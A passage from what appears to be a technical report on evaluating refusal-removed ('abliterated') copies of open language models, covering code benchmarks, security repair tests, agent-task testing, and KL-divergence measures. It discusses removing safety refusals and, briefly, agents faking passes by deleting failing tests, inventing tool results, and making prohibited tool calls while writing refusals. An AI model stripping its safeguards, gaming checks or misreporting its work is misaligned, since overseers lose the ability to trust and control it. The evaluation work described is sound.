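| Copy | Harmful prompts still refused | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, control | 20.5% | −53.0 | −33.6 |
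| Gemma-4-31B, a main copy | 0.6% | within 8 points | within 8 points |
| OLMo-2-32B, control | 0.5% | −13.4 | −19.2 |
| OLMo-2-32B, a main copy | 13.3% | within 8 points | −13.2 |
| OLMo-2-32B, another main copy | 3.6% | within 8 points | within 8 points |

The originals refused 89.3% (Gemma) and 83.2% (OLMo) of the same prompts. One Gemma copy lost nearly all its refusals without a large loss on either code test, while the control kept more refusals and lost half its HumanEval score. Users can't tell how well a particular copy writes code from its base model or the number of refusals removed. A small divergence from the original doesn't guarantee good code either, as a later section explains.

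The small average losses may understate the harm from removing refusals, because many of the 42 copies still refused a lot, and an edit that barely changes refusals may also have little effect on code. Together, the copies refused 31.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 80.2% for the originals, and one Gemma copy refused slightly more than its original.

Copies published by other people make this explanation less likely. Young tested eight of them. Four refused less often than Young's own best copy of the same model, and their average scores changed by no more than about 1 point. One copy of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7% of the harmful prompts.

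### Counting refusals as broken code

The problems in HumanEval and MBPP are harmless, so an unmodified model is unlikely to refuse them. In security work, however, refusals can account for almost all the apparent failures. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) tested whether programming models could produce training examples for software that detects vulnerabilities. They asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to add a named security weakness to safe Python code.

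The safe code consisted of 20 web applications and 50 shorter pieces. Each model received every request three times, which makes 60 and 150 requests. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Model and code | Original: refused | Original: valid Python | Derivative: refused | Derivative: valid Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, web applications | 0 | 60 of 60 | 1 | 56 of 60 |
| 3B, short code | 10 | 128 of 150 | 0 | 142 of 150 |
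| 7B, web applications | 44 | 15 of 60 | 0 | 60 of 60 |
| 7B, short code | 7 | 142 of 150 | 0 | 145 of 150 |
| 14B, web applications | 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 | 57 of 60 |
| 14B, short code | 150 | 0 of 150 | 0 | 145 of 150 |

The problem is clearest in the 7B model (7 billion parameters). On web applications, the original refused 44 of 60 requests and gave valid Python for 15 of the 16 it answered. Its success rate was therefore 25% across all requests but 94% across those it answered. The derivative gave valid Python for all 60. Of its 45 additional valid programs, 44 were for requests the original had refused, so only one could reflect better code. The original may have refused that request too, because the keyword-based classifier missed three refusals in a hand check of 100 replies.

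On the shorter code, the derivative produced more valid programs than the original (145 versus 142), but a smaller share of its answers were valid (96.7% of 150 versus 99.3% of 143). The original gave one invalid answer and the derivative gave five, which are too few to establish that removing refusals caused damage.

The 14B original refused all 210 requests, so it gave no answers to compare with the derivative's. Scoring every request for valid Python without accounting for refusals would show a rise from 0 to 96%. As Carleo and colleagues point out, that rise measures willingness to answer, not code quality.

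The 3B original never refused a web application, so its comparison with the derivative is the cleanest of these. The original wrote valid programs for all 60 requests and the derivative for 56, because the derivative refused once and wrote invalid code three times. The difference may be a small side effect of the edit or chance, since the 60 requests repeat only 20 prompts. On the shorter code, the original did worse than its derivative because it wrote long replies and ran out of tokens before finishing the program, so refusals weren't the only thing that made an original's code look broken.

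The 3B derivative wrote valid Python in 56 of 60 cases but made the requested change in only 15, compared with 19 for the original. Removing refusals did not give the small model the coding ability it lacked. In some failed attempts it copied the safe code and added a comment, and in others it changed the wrong part of the function.

Carleo and colleagues ran no unit tests on the programs, so the results don't show whether the code still did its original job. They accepted a derivative only after checking that it still wrote valid, plausible Python, and they remade any that failed. That screening partly explains the high validity in the later test, and a derivative downloaded from a public site may not have been screened. All the models that wrote the code ran in 4-bit form, which could have affected the smallest one most.

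### Repairing security flaws

*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested defensive work instead and evaluated the code further. (This is a different group from the one that studied enforced schemas.) The paper mainly compares Google's Gemma-4-31B with a public abliterated copy. In the largest repair test, each model had to fix 59 known vulnerabilities in real Java projects.

Each task was worded in three ways, giving 177 requests per model. One wording described an ordinary code review, another added that the review was authorized, and the third used professional security terms. The code was the same in all three.

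Overall, the derivative did much better. Its patches were usable in 67.8% of cases, could be applied to the source in 65.0% and compiled in 32.8%. The original's figures were 29.9%, 24.9% and 9.0%. Splitting the results by wording changes the picture, as do two further tests in Python and C/C++, which used only neutral wording. Each cell gives the original's count and then the derivative's:

| Patches that | Java, neutral (59) | Java, security wordings (118) | Python, neutral (71) | C/C++, neutral (65) |
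|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were usable | 32, 40 | 21, 80 | 68, 61 | 62, 54 |
| Applied to the source | 29, 38 | 15, 77 | 61, 58 | 58, 50 |
| Compiled | 11, 19 | 5, 39 | not applicable | 36, 29 |
| Blocked the attack | 3, 2 | 0, 10 | 6, 6 | not reported |
| Passed the final check | 2, 1 | 0, 5 | 6, 5 | 7, 4 |

"Usable" means the reply contained a patch the scoring program could extract. For Python, the second row counts patches that reached the test program.

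Li and colleagues don't count refusals separately here, but comparing results across request wordings gives an estimate of their effect. The original model produced 32 usable Java patches under neutral wording, 13 when the request mentioned authorization and 8 when it used security terms. The derivative produced 40 under neutral wording and averaged 40 under the other two. If the original had matched its neutral result under all three wordings, it would have produced 96 usable patches instead of 53. Its drop under the other two wordings therefore accounts for 43 of the derivative's 67-patch lead, or about two thirds.

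That two thirds is an estimate of the original model's reaction to security language, which was most likely caused by refusal. Some of those 43 replies may have been vague advice without a patch rather than refusals. But some of the original model's failures under neutral wording may also have been refusals, which would make refusal's share larger.

Refusal explains only part of the difference in Java. Under neutral wording, 48% of the derivative's usable patches compiled, compared with 34% of the original's, though the two models didn't necessarily produce usable patches for the same bugs. Even so, the derivative completed only 1 fix under that wording, while the original completed 2. Across all three wordings, the derivative completed 6 fixes (5.0% of its usable patches) and the original completed 2 (3.8%), so most of the derivative's lead in completed fixes came from answering more often.

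Neutrally worded prompts test coding ability best because they give the original model the least reason to refuse. Across the three languages, the original completed 15 of 195 repairs and the derivative completed 10. This difference is weak evidence of damage. Even if the derivative had missed five bugs that the original fixed and fixed none that the original missed, an exact McNemar test would give p of about 0.06. The final check also differed between languages, so the totals combine slightly different standards of success.

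### Finding flaws

The repair tests did not include the second pair, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and its abliterated copy. The diagnosis tests, which covered both pairs, required a model to decide whether code was vulnerable, name the type of weakness and identify the vulnerable line.

Both derivatives were better than their originals at locating the line. The Qwen derivative's first guess was right in 6.95% of 2,100 cases, compared with 4.10% for its original. The Gemma derivative's was right in 10.10%, compared with 9.00% for its original. The Qwen derivative also did better under neutral wording, by 10.00% to 6.57%, so the original's reaction to security terms can't be the only cause. But even the best of the four models was wrong about nine times in ten, so neither derivative's first guess would be much help on its own.

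The Gemma derivative named weaknesses correctly in 18% of neutrally worded requests (72 of 400), compared with 23% (92 of 400) for the original. When the requests used security language, the original fell to about 17% and the derivative rose slightly, to just under 19%.

Refusals can't explain most of the original model's fall. Only 32 of its 1,200 answers across the three wordings were unusable. Even if all 32 had come from one wording, they would have lowered its score there by about 2 points, and it fell by nearly 6. The model was still answering, but less accurately. Excluding refusals from the denominator would not correct for this, so a security test also needs some neutrally worded requests.

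In a further experiment with the Gemma pair, replacing neutral wording with security terms changed roughly 30% of the weakness labels in both the original and the derivative. Comparing one model's answers to the neutral request with the other's answers to the security request would therefore show many label changes unrelated to refusal removal.

### Unusable replies and exact text

Derivatives sometimes gave more unusable replies than their originals, which is a worrying sign for structured output. In the neutral Python and C/C++ repair tests, the Gemma original failed to give a usable patch 6 times in 136 and the derivative 21 times. The evidence of harm is weakest if the two models failed on entirely different requests, and even then an exact McNemar test gives p of about 0.006.

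The Qwen derivative shows the same pattern. When asked whether code was vulnerable, it gave unusable replies to 300 of 3,600 requests, compared with 124 for the original model. Because the derivative is less likely to refuse, malformed or unfinished answers are a more likely explanation for the increase than refusals, but Li and colleagues don't break the failures down by type.

In Java, by contrast, the derivative gave more usable patches even under neutral wording. The small p-value is also weaker evidence because Python and C/C++ were singled out after the results were known. The edit may not have caused the difference, because the publisher supplied the Gemma derivative already compressed, and that compression could have affected its output even though the original ran in the same 4-bit format. Still, the Python and C/C++ result is the clearest indication in these studies that a derivative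 may break a required format more often.

Across the three neutral tests, software could apply 148 of the original's 162 usable patches (91%) and 146 of the derivative's 155 (94%). A patch usually has to match the existing source text to be applied, so the application rate is a rough test of exact copying. If abliteration had damaged Gemma's ability to copy code exactly, the derivative's rate should have been lower than the original's.

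None of these tests covers edits across a repository, the full set of files in a software project. Renaming a function, for example, means finding and changing every call to it in the other files, and one missed call can break the program. Each HumanEval or MBPP problem requires only one function, and Li and colleagues supplied the code to be repaired. A model that copies a supplied passage perfectly may still open the wrong file or stop after changing three of five calls, and those failures appear only when it works as an agent.

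The modified models in all three studies were also abliterated copies, so the results don't directly measure uncensored fine-tunes, whose coding ability depends partly on the data used in their further training.

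## Testing multi-step agent work

A score on single calls isn't enough to judge how well a derivative works as an agent, because an agent may make dozens of calls and one bad call can ruin the whole task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and errors are independent. An original model that gets 99% of steps right finishes 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of its tasks, while a derivative that gets 97% right finishes 54%. A tester who saw only the 2-point gap on single calls could easily dismiss it as noise.

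### Recovery and linked errors

Real agents rarely fit those assumptions. Many errors aren't fatal, because the model can retry. If p is the share of steps a model gets right the first time, and r is the share of its errors that it repairs, each step succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)r. If r is 80%, the original model finishes 96% of 20-step tasks and the derivative 89%, so the gap shrinks to 7 points.

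Differences in how often models fix their own errors can also create a gap in task completion that doesn't show up in single-call scores. Suppose both models get 99% of steps right, but the original fixes 80% of its errors and the derivative only 40%. The original would then finish 96% of its tasks and the derivative 89%.

A model can correct a mistake only if something signals it. The business software that Ivanov and colleagues used returned an error message when a request was malformed, but it accepted orders that broke company policy without returning one.

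Errors also cluster, because one false assumption early in a job can make the rest of it wrong. One of the agents in that study had to scrap water-damaged circuit boards. It assumed they must be in a fridge and searched for a fridge location that didn't exist. The query worked but found nothing, so the agent concluded that the boards were already gone. Errors can also depend on the length of a session, as with Pi's malformed edits.

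If a model gets an average of 97% of steps right and can't recover from errors, it could fail anywhere from 3% to 60% of 20-step tasks, depending on how the errors cluster. It fails 3% if all the errors fall in the same few tasks, and 60% if no task contains more than one. At 99% per step, the range is 1% to 20%. The model with the lower single-call score could therefore finish more tasks, so the tester has to run whole tasks to compare the two models.

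### A paired test

Take the earlier example of renaming a function, in a project where five other files call it. A fair comparison of the two models would go like this:

1. Save the starting state, including the files, any database and the date the agent will see. Restore it before every run. Replace live websites with saved copies.
2. Give both models the same instructions, tools, step limit and time limit, as well as the matched settings described earlier.
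3. Run each task several times on each model, alternating between them so that any change in the server affects both.
4. Check the final state with a program. Here the project's tests should pass, the old name should be gone, and unrelated files should be unchanged.
5. Average the runs for each task, then compare the two models task by task.

For the reasons given earlier, the agent's own report can't replace step 4, and a published score can't replace the original's runs.

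Published agent scores can be hard to reproduce even with similar settings. In SWE-bench, agents fix real bugs in open-source projects, and the projects' own tests check the fixes. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a study of training data for agents, reran the public model OpenSWE-32B on 100 SWE-bench tasks and measured 44.0%. The model's developers had reported 62.4% on the full set of 500. The rerun used the developers' temperature, context length and step limit, and a harness configuration they supplied. If the 100 tasks were a random sample, the standard error would be about 5 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain the 18-point gap.

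More runs per task reduce noise, but only up to a point. Let n be the number of tasks and k the number of runs of each task per model. Let v be the average variance between runs of the same task, and t the standard deviation, across tasks, of the true change from original to derivative. The standard error of the average change is roughly:

√((t² + 2v/k) / n)

With t = 0.2 and v = 0.1, running 50 tasks once each gives a standard error of 6.9 points. Running each task four times reduces it to 4.2, while spending the same number of runs on 200 different tasks reduces it to 3.5. Repeating the same 50 tasks more often can't reduce it below 2.8.

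*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) illustrates normal practice, with three runs of each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and eight of each of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. For one of its models, SWE-bench Verified scores varied by about a point between runs, so a one-point difference between an original model and its derivative would be weak evidence of a real change.

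### What to log

The pass rate shows whether a derivative does worse, and the log helps explain why. Six kinds of event are worth counting:

| Event | Rule for counting it | Example in the renaming task |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid call | The parser or schema rejects it | An edit with a field that the schema doesn't contain |
| Repeated call | Same tool and arguments, with nothing changed in between | Listing the same folder three times |
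| Invented result | The model describes output that the log doesn't contain | "All 48 tests pass", when no tests ran |
| Failure to stop | The run reaches its step or time limit | Rereading files after the work is complete |
| Recovery | The model completes the step after an error message | Correcting a file path and trying again |
| Refusal in mid-task | The model declines to continue | Stopping at a file named `exploit_test.py` |

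A thinking loop counts as a failure to stop. Rerunning the tests after an edit isn't a repeated call, because the files have changed.

Testers should divide invalid and repeated calls by the total number of calls, since the two models may not make the same number. The total also matters because a derivative that gives up less readily could complete more tasks by making more calls, without choosing tools or arguments any better. In *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), a memory system helped agents complete tasks they had previously failed, and on those tasks they made about twice as many tool calls as before. A plain instruction not to give up before trying the available tools worked better than the memory system on two of three models.

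Testers also need to count refusals and unfinished runs separately. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one condition, GPT-6.1-sol at a high reasoning setting carried out only 0.2% of the harmful tasks, but it reached the step limit in 93% of those runs, so it mostly hadn't refused. Claude Opus 5 stopped on 23.8 to 32.5% of the harmless tasks, so a tester can't assume that an original model never stops during harmless work.

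### Why action sequences flip

Comparing the two models call by call, as with single requests, can overstate the harm in multi-step tasks, because sequences of actions differ far more often than results do. If the models have a 3% chance of choosing different calls at each step from the same history, they will diverge somewhere in 46% of 20-step tasks, even if every difference is harmless.

After the first difference, the models no longer have the same history. If the original opens the project's tests first and the derivative opens the source code, their second calls respond to different text, so a mismatch there isn't a second independent flip. Both models may still rename the function correctly in all five files. Two runs of the original could also diverge this way.

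Scoring the final state is fairer because any route that works can pass. To find where a failed run went wrong, a tester can go back to the first point where the two models' runs differ, give both models the same saved history several times, and compare their next calls. Fafuła's stock-market study used this approach, regenerating only the final decision. This method isolates one choice, but it can't measure how well a model recovers from its own mistakes.

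A final-state check can still pass a run in which the agent didn't do the task correctly. In the renaming task, for example, an agent could make the test suite pass by deleting the tests that fail. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) is about finding and fixing such false passes. To catch them, testers should read a sample of successful runs as well as failed ones.

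### What repeated runs add

τ-bench sets customer-service tasks like those in τ²-Bench, such as changing a passenger's flight. The agent has to question the passenger, follow the airline's policy and make the right calls. Its best-known contribution is a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task.

Suppose the original model always completes six of ten tasks and never completes the other four, while the derivative has a 60% chance on every task. Both average 60%, but over four runs the original's pass^4 is 60% and the derivative's is 0.6⁴, or 13%. A firm that runs the same job every night could rely on the original for six of the ten jobs and on the derivative for none.

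Pass^k is the chance that a model succeeds in all k runs of a task. If the model succeeds in c of n test runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. For example, six successes in eight runs give 15/70, or 21%, for k = 4. The tester then averages the estimates over tasks. Pass@k instead measures the chance of at least one success in k runs, so an erratic model can score well on it.

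### Refusing in words and acting through tools

A derivative's publisher usually measures refusals in plain chat, but what a model writes doesn't reliably predict its tool calls. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models with their refusals intact on matched requests with and without tools, and scored the written reply separately from the call. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to a prohibited call when tools were available. Gemma 3 27B sometimes wrote a refusal and made the prohibited call in the same reply.

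The prompts with tools also differed in wording, so the tools alone may not explain the change. The test covered single calls, and nobody executed them. But *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a similar split in seven other open-weight models, which wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the calls they made for harmful requests. Mistral-7B, by contrast, rarely called the tool for such requests but often gave a harmful answer from memory.

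Refusing in words and holding back a tool call seem to be partly linked. Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse in plain text, and some of those models then made fewer calls for harmful requests while still using the tool for harmless ones. Because the link is only partial, the two behaviours need separate counts in the log. Neither study tested a published derivative, so how far removing one behaviour weakens the other in those copies is unknown.

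Both studies also measured how often the models called tools for harmless requests. In Gupta and colleagues' test, Command R called tools for 40% of them and Llama 3.1 70B for 83%. Nawal and colleagues asked for a summary of a web page at a given address and got rates of 95 to 100%. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, since a model could answer many of Gupta and colleagues' requests without a tool but needed one to read the web page. A derivative's call rate is therefore hard to interpret without the original model's rate on the same tasks.

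### Results on derivatives

Searches turned up no comparison of an original model with its refusal-removed version on SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench or τ-bench, the standard benchmarks for long agent tasks, though a model card may include one. The available evidence on whether agent behaviour survives refusal removal comes from small, purpose-built tests.

The largest is by David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*. Their main subject is security work, but they also gave four pairs of models 20 harmless coding tasks, with five runs of each. Twelve were ordinary jobs such as finding a bug or explaining a failed test. The other eight were small repairs in the style of HumanEval and MBPP. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

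| Pair | Ordinary jobs, 60 runs: original, derivative | Small repairs, 40 runs: original, derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0, 24 | 0, 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0, 31 | 0, 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Gemma derivatives did much better than their originals. The original Gemma 31B scored zero in 100 runs, but that more likely reflects a poor fit with the test harness than an inability to do the work. It must have solved at least 53% of HumanEval in Young's tests, because one altered copy scored 53 percentage points lower.

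David and Gervais traced part of the original model's failure to the tool format. On ten security tasks with a strict format, the original broke the format in all 50 runs and the derivative in one. They then used a more forgiving controller, which repaired some malformed output and turned repeated file listings into a file read. This eliminated the format failures, but the original still solved none of the tasks, while the derivative succeeded in 10 of 50 runs. A mismatched template or quantizer could account for some of the remaining difference. Different publishers quantized the two 26B files, and David and Gervais recorded the templates but don't report comparing the rendered prompts.

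The repeats also make the gain look more certain than it is. For the 31B pair, 15 successes against none gives p of about 0.00006 if the 40 small repairs are treated as independent. David and Gervais tested by task and got 0.25, which implies that all 15 successes came from three tasks, each solved in all five runs.

The similar scores of the original and edited Qwen and Llama models don't show that agent skills survived, because the originals scored too low to drop much. On the security tasks, tool failures ended 124 of 150 runs for Llama's abliterated copy, compared with 35 of 150 for the original. The cause may be the edit or the packaging, but either way, a user who downloaded that copy would have had an agent that could barely use its tools.

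In an older test, the original models could do most of the tasks. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, 2024) reports that after refusal removal, successes on 24 harmless tasks fell from 21 to 19 for the 70B model and from 22 to 19 for the 8B model. Neither change was significant.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, suppressing the refusal direction in reasoning models typically cut their scores on difficult maths, science and logic questions by 5 to 30% in relative terms. If this also weakens an agent's planning, the agent could fail long tasks even when it writes every call correctly, but the study included no agent tasks.

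Independent checks of popular copies tend not to test agent work. *what does abliteration actually cost*, a LessWrong post, compares huihui-ai's copy of Qwen3.5-27B, which had about 216,000 downloads, with the original on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Neither set requires a tool call.

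## Whether divergence figures and general benchmarks can replace direct tests

Publishers often advertise a derivative by citing its KL divergence, which measures how far its next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and its scores on general tests of knowledge or reasoning. Both are easier to produce than a test of tool calls or agent work, but a derivative can do well on both and still be worse than the original at technical tasks.

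### What a KL divergence measures

Suppose a user has asked for JSON, and the model can start its reply with only two tokens, an opening brace or the word "Sure". The original gives the brace a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1. The derivative gives them 0.8 and 0.2. For each token, divide the original's probability by the derivative's, take the natural logarithm, and multiply by the original's probability. The KL divergence is the sum:

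KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037

A divergence of zero would mean that the probabilities hadn't changed. At temperature 0 the modified model still writes the brace, so this shift does no harm.

Now suppose the original gives the brace a probability of 0.51 and "Sure" 0.49, and the derivative swaps the two. The KL divergence is 0.0008, about 46 times smaller, but the derivative now begins with "Sure" and a strict parser rejects the reply.

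Publishers usually report first-token KL, which measures divergence only at the first token of each reply and averages it over a set of prompts. Young used 100 harmless requests. To measure divergence over whole answers, Young took the original models' replies to 350 other harmless prompts and fed them to each derivative one token at a time, a method called teacher forcing. The result is the average fall, from original to derivative, in the log probability of the original's tokens. In the first example, the brace would contribute ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.118.

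This full-answer figure ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 across Young's 42 main copies. At 0.279, a copy assigns the original's tokens about 24% less probability than the original does, on a geometric average.

### Small divergences and lost capability

Young compared first-token KL and full-answer divergence with the change in the five-test average across 56 modified models. The rank correlation with that change was −0.03 for first-token KL (95% interval −0.29 to +0.24) and −0.48 for full-answer divergence (−0.66 to −0.24). A correlation of −1 would mean that a larger divergence always went with a worse result, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

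Young selected only models with a first-token KL of 0.1 or less, 56 in all. Within that range, first-token KL did not separate the damaged models from the rest, though a sample that included badly disrupted models might have shown a stronger relation. The finding is still relevant to anyone choosing a derivative, because publishers are most likely to advertise a KL when it is small.

Four of the copies show how loosely either figure tracks the damage:

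| Copy of | First-token KL | Full-answer divergence | MBPP (code), points | Five-test average, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 0.099 | 0.004 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.049 | 0.055 | −13.2 | −4.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B, copy 1 | 0.055 | 0.026 | −8.4 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B, copy 2 | 0.085 | 0.279 | −4.2 | −2.2 |

First-token KL did not reliably track the losses in these models. The Mistral copy was almost at the limit for first-token KL but lost almost nothing, while the OLMo copy had half that KL and lost 13.2 points on code. The Gemma control that lost 53 points on HumanEval had a first-token KL of only 0.061. Full-answer divergence fits the Mistral result better, but it doesn't fit the second Gemma copy, which diverged five times as far from its original as the OLMo copy did and lost about half as much.

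The published figure can also be wrong. Young first measured a KL of 0.40 to 0.49 for five copies of Gemma-2-27B because the software applied a cap on certain internal scores in the original but not in the copies. With the cap restored, the same weights gave 0.07 to 0.11. A Qwen copy had a KL of 0.062 during the editing run, but the released file measured 0.098, so a model card that quotes the figure from the editing run may understate how much the downloaded file differs from the original.

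### Damage after the first token

In a hypothetical 40-token tool call that requests a temperature, the original model and its derivative both assign probability 1 to the marker that opens the call, so the first-token KL is zero. Their probabilities also match on every later token except the unit, where the original gives "celsius" 0.9 and "fahrenheit" 0.1, and the derivative gives 0.4 and 0.6.

The KL divergence is 0.55 at that one token but 0.014 averaged over the whole call. A publisher could present that average as excellent, even though the derivative model outputs the wrong unit every time at temperature 0.

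A program can fail because one `<` becomes `>`. Measuring divergence over the whole answer includes that token, but averaging over a long answer dilutes its effect. Teacher forcing also makes the derivative predict each token from the original model's text rather than its own, so the measurement can't show how one mistake leads to others.

Ordinary chat requests don't contain tool descriptions, schemas or a long history of earlier calls, so a derivative could match its original closely on them but behave differently when it has tools.

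### Total variation and changed tokens

Total variation is a simpler measure of the same shift. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, which equals the probability that has moved from some tokens to others. It is (0.1 + 0.1)/2, or 0.1, in the first example and 0.02 in the near-tie.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) tested both measures on 802 altered copies of 19 open models. Most of the changes were forms of compression, such as rounding weights or setting some to zero. Felicio fed each copy the original model's text (teacher forcing) and counted the positions where the most likely token changed.

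The share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation. The median ratio between the two was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. So an average total variation of 0.02 means about 2% of tokens change. If those changes were independent, 55% of 40-token calls would contain at least one changed token. In practice changes tend to cluster, so fewer calls are affected, and many changes do no harm.

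KL is harder to convert into changed tokens, because it grows with the square of a small shift. Suppose two derivatives each have an average KL of 0.01 over 100 tokens, but the first has a KL of 0.01 on every token and the second has a KL of 1 on one token and 0 on the rest. In Felicio's data, average total variation was about half the average square root of the tokens' KL. At that ratio, the first derivative would change about 5 tokens, while the second can change at most one.

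This makes it risky to compare KL figures from different model cards. Felicio looked at pairs of copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. When the copies came from different models and Felicio measured them on different text, the copy with the lower KL had the higher rate of changed tokens in 10.8% of pairs. Total variation ranked the copies wrongly in 1.3% of these pairs. When both copies came from one model and Felicio measured them on the same text, KL ranked them wrongly in only 0.2% of pairs.

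None of the copies had its refusals removed, and the close match between total variation and changed tokens may not hold for abliterated models. Compression pushes the top two tokens together about as often as it pushes them apart, but abliteration shifts a model consistently. If it mostly lowered the leading token's probability when the top two were close, up to about twice as many tokens could change as total variation suggests. If it mostly raised that probability, few would change. Felicio warns users to check the relation for fine-tuned models instead of assuming it.

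Like a flip rate, a count of changed tokens doesn't show whether the answers got worse. Felicio compressed Gemma-3-4B in two ways that gave the same KL divergence on maths problems and nearly the same share of changed tokens. One copy lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### Averages that hide a damaged model

An average benchmark score can conceal damage to a particular model. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared four tools for removing refusals, using models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. Three of the tools have before-and-after scores on the same three models. Their changes on the GSM8K maths problems, in percentage points, were:

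| | DeepSeek 7B | Mistral 7B | Yi-1.5 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | −4.5 | −0.2 | −18.8 | −7.8 |
| Tool B | −1.0 | −0.9 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| Tool C | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Tool A's average does not represent any of its three models. Its Mistral copy showed almost no change in maths, while its Yi copy solved 52% of the problems, down from 71%. Tool B's average is near zero partly because a gain on Yi offset two losses.

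The standard error of each change is at most about 1.9 points, so chance could explain every result for tools B and C, but not the fall of 18.8 points. But each cell comes from a single run on a single model, so the table doesn't establish which tool is generally safer.

Some of Yi's loss may come from answer formatting, because Young used a strict rule for finding the final answer, and such a rule lowered one Gemma derivative's score by about 20 points. But the Yi copy also lost about 1.5 points on each of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, where the wording of an answer does not affect the score. Those losses are nearly three standard errors, so some of the damage is probably real.

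First-token KL would have been a poor guide to how much these three copies from Tool A lost. It was highest for Mistral (0.317), which lost almost nothing, and lower for Yi (0.248). DeepSeek had the lowest value of the eight models measured (0.043) but still lost 4.5 points in maths. Young's 2025 comparison nevertheless describes DeepSeek as having "excellent capability preservation".

### Whether careful editing avoids the cost

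Defenders of abliteration can argue that crude editing causes the losses and that a careful edit would avoid them. Two informal experiments published on a forum are relevant to this argument. Both used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

One tester examined a widely downloaded copy of Qwen3.5-27B that its publisher, huihui-ai, describes as crude. The tester expected poor execution to cause about three quarters of the copy's loss, and made a second copy with a method that checks each candidate edit for its effect on harmless prompts.

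| | Original | huihui-ai's copy | Careful copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 58.4% | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| Harmful prompts refused, of 39 | 35 | 7 | 0 |

The careful copy recovered less than 1 of the 7 points. The tester concluded that about 88% of the loss came from abliteration itself, but that figure is too precise because it rests on one pair of copies and a difference that could easily be chance. The careful edit also removed more refusals, so the two copies weren't matched on refusal removal. Even so, a careful edit with a KL divergence of 0.034 lost 6 points.

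On MMLU, huihui-ai's copy lost only 0.7 points. A publisher who reported MMLU alone would have missed the drop in truthfulness.

The other experiment, described under flip rates, found that an abliterated Qwen model made more false statements. It also used a carefully edited copy, with a KL of 0.034. Its author blames careless edits for abliteration's reputation for breaking models. The author also objects to the multiple-choice format, because simple shortcuts can find the right answer about two thirds of the time without using the question. When the author offered only one true and one false answer, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 49.9% to 46.3%, a smaller loss than the 6 points in the first experiment.

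The author also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. Its accuracy was 87.3% before the edit and 86.7% after. The model therefore seems to have kept the information but become more likely to state falsehoods.

The proposed explanation for why KL didn't reflect this is plausible. The harmless prompts didn't include such questions, and a small shift is enough to change an answer when two options are nearly tied. But the author never measured KL on the TruthfulQA questions, so the second part is untested.

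As with the false statements, the loss on the two-answer questions varied between models, and Yi-1.5-9B showed no significant change. Yi's maths score, however, fell 18.8 points under Tool A and rose 1.5 under Tool B. How the edit was made evidently mattered a great deal for Yi's maths but seems to have mattered little for Qwen's truthfulness. A claim that careful editing prevents these losses therefore needs evidence for the particular model and skill.

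### A claim of 95% retention

In *Does abliteration ruin model quality?*, a company that offers abliterated models through an API claims that these models keep more than 95% of their baseline benchmark scores when abliteration is "applied correctly". The page names four benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and HumanEval) but gives no scores. The condition "applied correctly" also makes the claim hard to refute, since the company could say that any damaged model had been edited incorrectly.

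The results above show how much the claim depends on the choice of tests. Tool A's copy of Yi kept 98% of the original's score on both MMLU and HellaSwag but only 73% on GSM8K, which isn't on the company's list. Both abliterated copies of Qwen3.5-27B kept less than 90% of the original's score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, which is on the list.

A model that keeps 95% of its original score can also fail much more often. If the original gets 90% of tool calls right, a derivative that keeps 95% of that score gets 85.5% right. The failure rate rises from 10% to 14.5%, or 45% more failed calls. None of the four benchmarks tests tool calls.

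### What these figures can screen out

A large fall on a relevant benchmark is a good reason to reject a derivative for that kind of work, once the tester has ruled out cut-off answers and errors in extracting them. A high divergence is weaker evidence, because Tool A's Mistral copy had a KL divergence of 0.317 without a measurable loss, and a software setting can inflate the figure. A high divergence does justify checking the set-up and then testing the model.

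| Figure | What a bad result justifies | What a good result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| First-token KL | Checking the settings, then direct tests | Any damage after the first token |
| Full-answer divergence or total variation | Direct tests, especially of long outputs | A rare change that ruins a call |
| General benchmark | Rejection for the skill it tests | Damage to other skills, including tool calls |

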